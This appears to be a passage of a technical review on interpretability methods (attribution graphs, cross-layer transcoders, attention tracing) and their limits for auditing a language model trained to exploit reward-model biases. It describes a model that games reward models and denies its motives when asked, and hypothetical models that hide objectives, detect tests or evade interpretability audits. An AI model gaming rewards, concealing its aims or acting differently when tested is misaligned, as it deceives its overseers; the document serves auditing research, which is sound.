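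The behaviours are somewhat related. Several of the trained biases involve ending a response with an irrelevant suggestion, such as a film recommendation, a reminder to vote or advice to drink bottled water. The advice about 9-1-1 is similar, and an extra rhyme is loosely similar too. A model could learn a broad habit of adding something to finished answers, and the features for adding to finished text in the first two graphs would fit this well. In the law-school conversation, a trained reminder even appears under the wrong topic.

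But a broad habit would not lead the model to mention 9-1-1 in particular. The version trained without the documents was trained on the same kinds of endings, but it exploited the held-out biases barely more often than the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. The comparison is slightly unfair because that version also learned the trained biases less well, but the gap between 20% and 45% is large.

The graphs also show that one group of features contributes to all four behaviours: the rhyme, the advice about 9-1-1, the reminder to vote and the chocolate. If the behaviours were separate habits, there would be no reason to expect this. It seems most likely that the model has both a shared mechanism that draws on its knowledge of the biases and some independent habits for behaviours it practised often. Three conversations are too few to show which of the other biases rely on the shared mechanism and which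 are independent habits.

### Could it be an association with the assistant role?

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the bias features represent a topic. The documents are about AI assistants, so the model may associate being an assistant with the Oxford study. When a conversation turns to law, the active features for the study and for law would together lead the model to recall what the study said about law, and it would write about 9-1-1 without aiming for a score.

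This recall would cause the behaviour just as an objective would, so the inhibition experiments can't distinguish the two. They only rule out an association that has no effect on the output. Comparing texts with and without dialogue formatting can't distinguish the two explanations either, because both predict that the features will be active when the model is playing the assistant.

The training results are more useful. After reading the documents, the model knew about the biases but exploited them little or no more than before. If recall were enough, exploitation should have risen at that stage. However, the researchers had put a special tag before each document to stop its contents leaking into the model's other text, and they note that exploitation did rise when they left out the tag. Some of the behaviour can therefore come from exposure to the documents alone.

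Lindsey and colleagues do not report whether the bias features were already active in all 100 dialogues before the model had any practice at exploiting biases, nor do they report a comparison with the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the features were already active in all of them, their constant activity would come from reading about AI assistants. If they became constantly active only during fine-tuning, that would support the explanation Lindsey and colleagues prefer.

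Biases against something would better distinguish recall of the documents from an objective of scoring well. The documents repeatedly connect discussions of the environment with climate change, so a model that merely recalled them should mention climate change more often, while a model that aims for high scores should mention it less, because the documents say that reward models penalize it. In the model that aims for high scores, the bias features should suppress words that the topic would normally promote. All three published graphs concern things that reward models supposedly favor, for which recall and an objective predict the same output.

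Researchers could also teach two copies of a model opposite biases. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* (2026) describes training one copy on documents claiming that the grader prefers one style and the user or developer prefers another, then training the second copy with those preferences swapped. Training only one copy would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that graders reward a certain coding style and then starts to use it, it may be aiming for the reward, but the documents may also have made that style more salient or led the model to infer that users like it. In a training run from OpenAI's o3 family, the copies favored the grader's preferences more strongly as reinforcement learning went on, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

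Marks and colleagues partly address this problem by stating in the training documents that users dislike the biases. But they don't report training a second copy of the model on the opposite biases. To test the added rhyme, that copy would train on documents saying that reward models penalize rhymes about the task, then go through the same fine-tuning on other biases. If the graphs do show an objective of pleasing reward models, the copy's bias features should make "And now" less likely after a poem.

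The test with news articles is the closest substitute, because it compares reward models with other groups that have the same preference. It also includes several dislikes, such as bulleted lists, which the model could satisfy only by leaving something out. But the published score averages over likes and dislikes, and the test involved no graphs, so we don't know whether the bias features were responsible.

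A similar test on the Llama replication found no special treatment of reward models. In *When are concealment features learned*, Hoffend told the model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred certain content, and it complied in 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of cases respectively. This is weak evidence against the objective. The compliance checks were crude, counting any response with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, and Hoffend did not measure how often the model would have passed them without a stated preference. The published code also omits the dialogue formatting, and the bias features in the Claude version were almost never active without it.

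### What the interventions leave open

Lindsey and colleagues do not report a control with random features like the one Hanna and Ameisen used for articles and nouns. The best comparison would be with other features that are always active when the model plays the assistant. Inhibiting any of these might make the model act less like the fine-tuned assistant and so weaken all the behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, whatever the features represent. It would also help to know whether the model still answered ordinary questions well with the bias features inhibited.

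The reported experiments also only suppress features, which gives weaker evidence than a swap like the one from Texas to California. An equivalent test would activate the bias features in a text without dialogue formatting, or in a conversation where the model had behaved normally, and check whether the model began to exploit whichever bias fitted the topic.

An earlier result suggests that this might not work reliably. Marks and colleagues steered the same model with features from a sparse autoencoder and found that the size of the effects usually made sense but the direction often did not. For some biases, strengthening a bias feature made the model less likely to exploit the bias, and they did not understand why. The CLT features behaved as expected in the three published cases, but it is hard to know from so few how often they would.

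### The missing graph of concealment

All three graphs show why the model exploits a bias, but none shows how it conceals its aim by answering innocently when a user asks about its motives.

The training makes two explanations plausible. One of the 47 trained biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to admissions of flawed training. Denial could therefore be another way to please reward models, produced by the same features as the rhymes and the chocolate. In that case the secrecy would serve the objective, as scheming requires. Or the model may have learned a separate habit of deflecting such questions. Reinforcement learning strongly encouraged such a habit, because the reward for concealment ranged from −5 to 5, while all the other biases together could add at most 2.

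The second explanation has some support. After reading that reward models punish admissions, the model still confessed in 39% of its responses to probing prompts. It mostly stopped only after direct training against confession. In the Llama replication, Hoffend found that certain features associated with deflection distinguished concealing responses from confessing ones only after the equivalent training stage. However, these features are only correlated with concealment, and they come from a different model.

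A graph of a denial could help decide between the two. Researchers could ask the model why it put chocolate in the soup, trace the first words of its excuse, and see whether the bias features promote them. Steering would be harder to interpret than it was for the rhyme. If researchers inhibited the bias features and the model still didn't confess, the denial might not depend on those features, or the same features might carry the information the model would need to confess.

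## How much of the computation do the graphs leave out?

The local replacement model's output always matches the original model's, because the error terms make up any difference between the CLT's estimates and the real MLP outputs. If the CLT had lacked features for the reward-model biases, the local replacement model would still have written the extra rhyme word for word. The outputs would match even if the CLT had never been trained and its features were never active. Its estimate of every MLP output would then be zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the graph would contain only input tokens, error nodes and an answer. An exact match is therefore no evidence of a good explanation. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the computation goes through the error terms.

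### How good is the imitation?

One way to measure how much the graphs leave out is to remove the error terms and run the replacement model on its own. Ameisen and colleagues did this for their 18-layer research model, using short passages from a public collection of training text. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, because nearly certain tokens reveal little. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

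This test is demanding because a single mistake at any layer can make the final answer wrong. Agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text, where many tokens are easy to predict. But a token that reveals something about a model's goals is unlikely to be easy to predict, so the filtered figure is more relevant.

A less strict measure is the normalised reconstruction error, the size of the CLT's errors relative to the MLP outputs. It was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The CLT for Haiku did worse even though it had three times as many features and used more of them per token (235, compared with 88). Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that more capable models will be easier to imitate.

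### Completeness and replacement

Neither measure shows how much the errors matter to a particular graph, since a large error can have little effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores based on the influence calculation described earlier.

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. Let uₜ be the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, and Iₜ the node's influence on the output. Then

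completeness = Σₜ Iₜ (1 − uₜ) / Σₜ Iₜ

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that follows paths all the way from input tokens through features alone. The rest starts at error nodes, because input tokens and error nodes are the only nodes with no incoming edges.

In a made-up graph, the output node gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from errors. The feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from errors. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score weights the output node at 1 and the feature at 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 ≈ 0.78. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for each well-explained step, while the replacement score falls at every step where some input comes from errors.

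Ameisen and colleagues give a pair of real graphs for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Replacement model (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Even with the CLT, 39% of the influence on the answer starts in error nodes. The CLT explains each step only slightly better, but it explains whole paths much better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, suggests that this is because its paths are shorter and have fewer chances to run into an error node. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. If every step keeps 80% of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 60% of it, and if every step keeps 78%, a path of 3.7 steps keeps 40%. Those path lengths come from the graphs about capital cities, so the close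 fit is partly luck. The improvement is useful only if the model's computation really follows the shorter paths.

Comparing scores across models is risky. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B, even though the CLTs fail to explain 20% to 30% of the variance in what they imitate. They also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. The scores also depend on the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) adapts the method to features that describe a whole turn of conversation. It reports that both scores rose as conversations got longer, but does not settle why.

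Both scores also overstate how much of the computation is understood, because they count a feature as explained whether or not anyone knows what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between a feature's label and its real meaning another major source of error.

### What pruning costs

The scores above are for complete graphs, which nobody can read. After pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the discarded nodes as errors and calculate completeness again. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", they got:

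| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default is a reasonable tradeoff for someone who wants to know the main reason for an answer, but not for an auditor looking for a minor reason.

The simple diagrams in the case studies leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because they often omit necessary but boring parts, such as features that identify a prompt as a maths problem. Neuronpedia does score diagrams of this kind. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* explains that these scores give credit only for features the user has put into a group, so they measure how much of the graph the user has accounted for.

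Lindsey and colleagues judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies presumably come from that quarter.

### A refusal with no visible cause

In some graphs, error nodes hide the steps that researchers most want to see. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for an office macro that searches for passwords, with the letters and capitals of the important words scrambled ("TAhT SEaRChEs fOS"). The model refused, and features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, so something in the scrambled words must have led it to recognise a harmful request. But almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

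They were not surprised, because the prompt was very unlike the CLT's training text. Larger errors are likely on such inputs.

The first is rarity. Training minimises the average error, so a feature is worth learning only if it helps often enough. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens would appear about 1,600 times in the 16 billion tokens used for Haiku's largest CLT, and ignoring it would hardly change the average error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test on artificial data with known features, most of them rare. Sparse autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Reconstruction error can therefore be low even when nearly all the rare features are missing.

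The second problem is that sparse autoencoders fail on combinations of features that were absent from their training data, even when each feature was present separately. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines why. Both problems can occur in text that is ordinary for the language model. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), autoencoders trained on web pages missed structure in computer code, most clearly in features for whitespace.

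This makes goals harder to find, because many of the situations in which a hidden objective would matter most are rare, such as when a model discovers a way to disable its monitoring or is told that its developers plan to retrain it. If the shopping assistant favours its brand in everyday comparisons, the CLT has plenty of chances to learn the relevant features. But the CLT's training data may include nothing similar to a case where the assistant does something drastic only when it learns that the brand is about to go bankrupt.

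An auditor could at least treat unusually large errors as a warning to distrust a graph. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error similarly for image models, steering them only when the error is low. But an auditor who distrusts the graphs with large errors has to give up on the method in those cases.

### Features that something has switched off

Even if the CLT made no errors, the graphs would still leave out some of the computation, because they show only active features. Sometimes a model does something because a feature is *not* active.

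In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. When the model invents facts about someone, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a question adds 2.0 to the input of one of these features, a "familiar name" feature subtracts 1.5, and the threshold is 1.0. The total is 0.5, so the "can't answer" feature is inactive and the graph has no node for it. The "familiar name" feature is active and may well have a node, but the graph can't show its edge to the "can't answer" feature, which is the edge that matters most.

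An attribution graph shows suppression when the suppressed target is in the graph for some other reason. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, basketball features have negative edges to "football", which was a likely enough answer to have its own output node. If suppression succeeds completely, the target can be missing from the graph, and the suppression then doesn't appear either.

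Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they have to choose it from tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active for at least one of the two. They also suggest, but have not tested, searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers usually look for pairs of features that are active together, and a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as it.

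A model could easily conceal a preference by suppression. If it has features for admitting the preference, and training against confession taught it to switch them off, the graph of a denial might show only a polite and innocent answer. Comparing prompts could help here too. The model trained to please reward models still confessed occasionally, so researchers could look for features that are active in its confessions but not in its denials. They couldn't make this comparison with a model that never confesses.

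### Would a better dictionary help?

Whether larger or better-trained dictionaries (sets of learned features) would fix the errors depends on what the errors contain. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders and may not fully apply to CLTs.

In the standard study, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error vector from the model's activations with a simple linear formula. The formula predicted about half of the error on average, with a range of 15% to 72%, though it should have failed if the errors were random noise. They think the predictable part includes features that the autoencoder has not learned yet. The rest seems to be different in kind, because as the dictionary grew, it stayed about the same size in the middle layers they studied, provided that the number of active features stayed fixed. Restoring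 either part to the model separately reduced the damage from leaving out the error, roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts matter to what the model does.

For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the share of variance that an autoencoder with n features leaves unexplained:

unexplained share ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

According to this formula, 16,000 features leave 31% unexplained and a million leave 22%. The share never falls below 18.6%, however many features we add. That floor is an extrapolation, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* rightly warns that nobody has proved it irreducible. Ameisen and colleagues also saw large but diminishing returns when they added features to their CLTs. It worries me more that larger autoencoders did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Extra features seem to reduce the error a little in many places instead of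 fixing the worst cases.

Better training might help more than a larger dictionary, but it also has limits. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower and more accurate search for the right features, which reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested a similar approach on artificial data. This helped a lot when the dictionary was accurate, but much less when the dictionary was large and many features were rare, because the dictionary was then wrong. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a mathematical reason why a gap can persist. If a missing feature varies widely while the learned features are inactive, the dictionary can settle into a state where no small change would capture the missing feature.

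Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did without a dictionary and traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B through the MLPs' own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error. About 200 neurons were enough to account almost fully for whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. The team also found small groups of neurons that linked a city to its state, as in the Dallas example, and could change the answer by steering them. However, neurons are harder to label, and Ameisen and colleagues found them much less interpretable than transcoder features.

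### An objective in the error terms

In the earlier example, the model trained to please reward models added a rhyme after its poem about roses. If the CLT had trained on text without the fictional documents and had learned no bias features, the model would have behaved the same way, but error nodes would have replaced the bias features in the graph. A reader would see poetry features leading to features for adding more text, plus some unexplained input of the kind that every graph contains, and would naturally conclude that the model has a habit of embellishing poems.

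The law-school graph would appear to show a habit of giving civic advice, and the soup graph would hardly change, since most of the support for "chocolate" came from other features. Nothing in the three graphs would connect them, because error nodes have no labels and a reader can't tell that the same piece is missing from each.

An auditor who suspected this could collect the error vectors from many conversations and check whether they share a direction that is absent when the model isn't playing the assistant. Such a direction may well exist, since the errors are partly predictable. Steering along it could then show that it causes the rhymes and the advice about 9-1-1. But the auditor would have to use the model's behaviour to work out what the direction represents, which labeled features were meant to make unnecessary.

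## What is lost when attention is held fixed?

Error nodes in an attribution graph show where the transcoders fail to explain part of a computation, but they don't show what can be lost by holding attention fixed. Because the local replacement model treats attention patterns as constants, a graph could have no error nodes and still leave out the main reason for an answer.

### The two halves of an attention head

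In an attention head, the query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the head takes information from, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from them.

Let x_q be the residual stream at the position that receives the information, and x_k the stream at a position it might come from. The QK circuit combines the two, using a fixed matrix, into a score:

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

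The head then converts its scores into the attention pattern, whose weights are positive and sum to 1:

α(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σⱼ exp(score(q, j))

Finally, the OV circuit transforms each position's stream with another fixed matrix, and the head adds the weighted sum to the stream at q:

output(q) = Σₖ α(q, k) W_OV x_k

An attribution graph traces only the OV circuit, because it holds the attention weights α constant. In the real model, a feature can also change the output by changing those weights.

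Suppose a head can attend to two positions. From the first, it would copy one unit of support for the right answer, and from the second, nothing. A feature at the receiving position raises the first position's score by 4.4, which moves its attention weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The support for the right answer is then:

| | Feature active | Feature removed | Effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
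| Local replacement model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The graph attributes all 0.9 to whatever is at the first position. The feature that directed attention there has an edge of zero, although the answer mostly depends on it. The completeness and replacement scores could still both be perfect.

Steering won't reveal the problem if researchers also freeze attention during the experiment, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Removing the feature would again change nothing, which would seem to confirm the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, so their experiments mainly test indirect effects further along a path.

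### Graphs that miss the main step

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation. They say that in many other cases, holding attention fixed made their graphs "essentially useless".

The simplest example given is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output "Sally", so it shows that the model copied the name but not why it copied that word. Earlier research had already explained this kind of copying in tiny models, so on this prompt the newer method explains less than the older one. In those models, certain heads attend to a word because the word before it matches the current one.

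In another example, the model was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it leaves out the most important step, which is how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

The model also completed a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). The graph has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but nothing in it explains why one concept leads to its opposite. The researchers suspected that special attention heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but they could not check this with the graph.

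A weak edge is therefore hard to interpret. In the graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has little influence on the rest of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends. If so, the graph understates the word's importance.

One of the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that freezing attention can even reverse the result of an experiment. The model had begun to comply with a harmful request, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused. According to the graph, features for the start of a sentence helped to promote "However". The researchers switched these features off in two ways:

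- With attention frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly.
- With attention free to change, the model went on complying.

The first result alone would suggest that the features affect only the wording of the refusal, but the second suggests that the model needs them to refuse at all. In a related experiment, activating a feature for the harmful task earlier in the response could make the model refuse immediately, but only when attention was free to change.

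Running an intervention twice, once with attention held fixed and once with it free to change, takes little compute, and a large difference between the results suggests that the feature acts through attention. But researchers first have to suspect the feature, and they have little reason to if its edges in the graph are close to zero.

### An objective that directs attention

A hidden objective could work largely by determining which information a model uses. Suppose a customer gives the shopping assistant ten reviews and asks which of two kettles to buy. The brand features increase attention to praise for the brand's kettle and decrease attention to complaints about it. In the graph, features for "heats quickly" and "easy to clean" lead to the recommendation. Every edge is accurate, and a reader would conclude that the assistant based its advice on the reviews. Pruning might remove the brand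 features because none of their edges are strong enough to keep.

The cosine example has this kind of gap, because its graph would look the same whether the model attended to the user's suggested answer in order to please the user or because that answer was the only number available.

The same problem arises when a model detects signs that it is being tested. Suppose a model has the goal of passing safety tests, and its prompt contains an obviously invented company name. If the model copies information about the name to later tokens, the graph may show "this is a test" features leading to a cautious answer, but it won't show what made the model attend to the name. The problem would be worse if the "test" features acted only by increasing attention to the safety rules in the prompt. The graph would then show the rules leading to a cautious answer, just as it would for a model that always follows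 them.

An objective can still show up in a graph when attention is held fixed. In the model trained to please reward models, the bias features had edges to features for adding an extra rhyme, so part of their influence did not depend on changing attention. Those graphs can't show whether the bias features also changed where the model attended. An edge from a suspicious feature is therefore stronger evidence for an objective than a missing edge is against one.

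### Tracing the query-key circuit

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Their method uses the fact that a score depends on two streams multiplied together. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

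Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the receiving position, and bⱼ and gⱼ are those of feature j at the other position. A pair of features with a large positive term strongly increases attention. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions, so researchers look only at the largest terms.

Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge, because the original graphs add up the contributions of all heads. Kamath and colleagues calculated each head's share, which they call its head loading. This is difficult when two features are many layers apart, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. To avoid this, they replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge spans a single layer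 and can't pass through a chain of heads.

This makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear, so they may be hard to interpret or hold only very close to the original prompt. The researchers also tried a transcoder-like replacement for the attention layers, and sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. Both approaches accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

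The new method filled in much of what the earlier graphs had missed. In the Aunt Sally prompt, it found two steps:

1. At "Sally", features for first names combine with features for titles on the word "Aunt". This makes certain heads copy information about the title, and "Sally" gains features for the name of an aunt or uncle.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They copy "Sally".

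To test the second step, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of the important heads. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. The test is well targeted because the heads' OV circuits could still copy everything they had copied before.

Researchers had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's attention heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to the name when earlier ones stop. An auditor who changed a single head might therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the head was unimportant.

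For the French antonym, a limited group of attention heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" helped direct these heads' attention. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model's output shifted towards "petit" and synonyms such as "faible".

In the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to text with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the model has to pick an option. The researchers confirmed this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C. But explaining attention doesn't fill the other gaps in a graph. They could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

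A fourth example shows why it matters which head carries an edge. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" lead to the answer, and the differences between these features don't explain why the answers differ. The heads that carry the edges explain it, because one group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. The researchers changed the answer from yes to no by replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' QK circuits. The same heads also appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

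The method explains a head's score for a position, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A model may attend to one sentence because something lowered the score of another. Researchers can find the terms that lowered a score if they look, but the method doesn't yet pick out the important ones automatically. They normally start from an edge in the graph, and a position with almost no attention has almost no edges. This limitation is especially relevant to hidden objectives, because if the brand features made the shopping assistant ignore a complaint, the auditor would have to think to check that complaint.

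Kamath and colleagues did not study a hidden objective, a sign of being tested or the user's hint in the cosine example, but their method seems well suited to studying the hint. Researchers could find the attention heads that carried the suggested 4 forward and list the pairs of features behind their attention. Features for agreeing with the user would support the explanation that the model was acting to please the user, while features for a missing number would suggest that it was filling in that number.

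### Replacing attention or making it sparse

Attention layers can also be replaced with readable substitutes, as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes one called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which breaks an attention layer into simpler units. Combining Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model produced a clear graph of the kind of copying in the Aunt Sally prompt, but the model was too weak to show anything more interesting.

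In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues noted in their joint review that nobody had yet reproduced attention tracing on open models. Neuronpedia has since added attention graphs that do something similar with Lorsa. In its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which covers Qwen3-1.7B, Lorsa units appear as nodes next to transcoder features. For each Lorsa node, the site lists the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. The original graphs lacked this information, but it comes from a second imitation of the model, which can have its own errors.

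In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead gave GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo extra training that penalised every attention connection between two positions while keeping prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

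They then trained CLTs on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2. Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse version. The time to analyse a graph fell from hours to minutes. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse version carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original.

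But the sparse model differs from the original, and its average loss could stay almost the same even if the extra training weakened a hidden objective or changed how it worked. An auditor could trust the result more if the developer released the sparse model itself. Draye and colleagues also found that training a CLT for OLMo would take too many resources, so they made attribution graphs only for GPT-2. Their tasks involved copying letters, tracking names and choosing larger numbers, none of which requires a lasting objective.

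*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few readable parts, without changing the model. The paper uses this method to study how attention depends on categories of meaning and on which items belong together. The method could help explain an attention score, but the paper does not apply it to goals either.

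Many newer tools still hold attention patterns fixed. Draye and colleagues freeze them in their CLT-Forge library but plan to add the sparse method. *DifFRACT* leaves the problem to future work, and *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a replacement model that takes its attention patterns from the original model.

The public replication of the model trained to please reward models is the obvious place to try attention tracing on a hidden objective, but it has about forty times as many parameters as the Qwen model on Neuronpedia.

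## Can a graph show steps that the model does not take?

A graph could describe the wrong computation even if it had no error nodes and researchers could explain every attention pattern in it. The graph describes the replacement model, which is trained to match the original model's outputs at each layer, regardless of the steps it uses. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the replacement model's steps match the original's.

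In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations, and even a clumsy description is true if its features add up to those activations. A transcoder describes a computation, and it can reach the same result as the model by different steps, just as different algorithms can sort the same list.

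His example is a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these two units for each input. He then made 5% of the training examples identical, with a 1 in the first three positions and a 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this example and produced its whole output, and the ordinary features for those three positions shifted so that they no longer responded to it. The transcoder had memorised an example that the model treats like any other. This makes sense given the sparsity penalty, because the example now needs one active feature instead of three.

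Olah calls the note very preliminary, but ordinary training text contains many repeated passages. A graph of a stock refusal, for example, might therefore contain a feature for the whole phrase even if the model assembles the phrase from parts.

Per-layer transcoders have to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's input, which limits how far they can diverge from the model. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because its early features can write a later layer's output directly, without using anything computed in between.

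### Two steps become one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed this with a small network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew its steps. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes

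e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)  
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes the answer from these results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each true XOR adds 1 to the sum, so i is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. For example, a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1 give e = 1 and h = 1, so i = 1. If d is −1 instead, h and i are both 0.

A CLT with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the output of both layers perfectly. But under enough pressure towards sparsity, its second-layer features were never active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false. A graph from this CLT would show a single step from the inputs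 to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and disappears if they do not reach the second layer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

A reader of an early write-up objected that faithfulness matters only if a graph leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. For example, with a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the formulas give e = 3 and i = 2, so the network's answer is positive although c XOR d is false. A lookup table learned from the 16 normal inputs would not necessarily make the same mistake. The researchers had not run this test and found it interesting, but they wanted a stricter standard. Two networks might multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, yet a graph of one would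 misdescribe how the other works.

*How far can observation take us* uses the term "observational faithfulness" for agreement between an explanation and the model on every input, and asks whether that is enough to pick the right explanation. An auditor can mostly accept this standard, because the auditor wants to know what a model will do in untested situations. But the auditor can't check agreement in those situations and has to predict from the steps in the graph, so wrong steps can still lead to wrong predictions.

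### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty described earlier depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If the quantity inside the tanh is 1 for a feature that writes to one layer, the feature's penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, leaving out λ. If the feature also writes an equally long vector to a second layer, the joined vector becomes √2 times as long, and the penalty rises by about 0.13 to tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89. Activating a similar feature in the second layer instead would add another 0.76, about six times that increase. The penalty therefore favours giving an early feature more decoders over using a later feature, whether or not the model does something important in between.

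A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, which should limit how many steps a CLT can skip. The toy network has only 16 inputs, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table may be infeasible for realistic text. But a CLT with millions of features has ample capacity for partial lookup tables.

They suggest penalising the length of each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is about twice that for writing to one. They had not tested this when they proposed it. Another researcher tried it on Qwen-3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. A second suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest jumps.

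### Signs of skipped steps in language models

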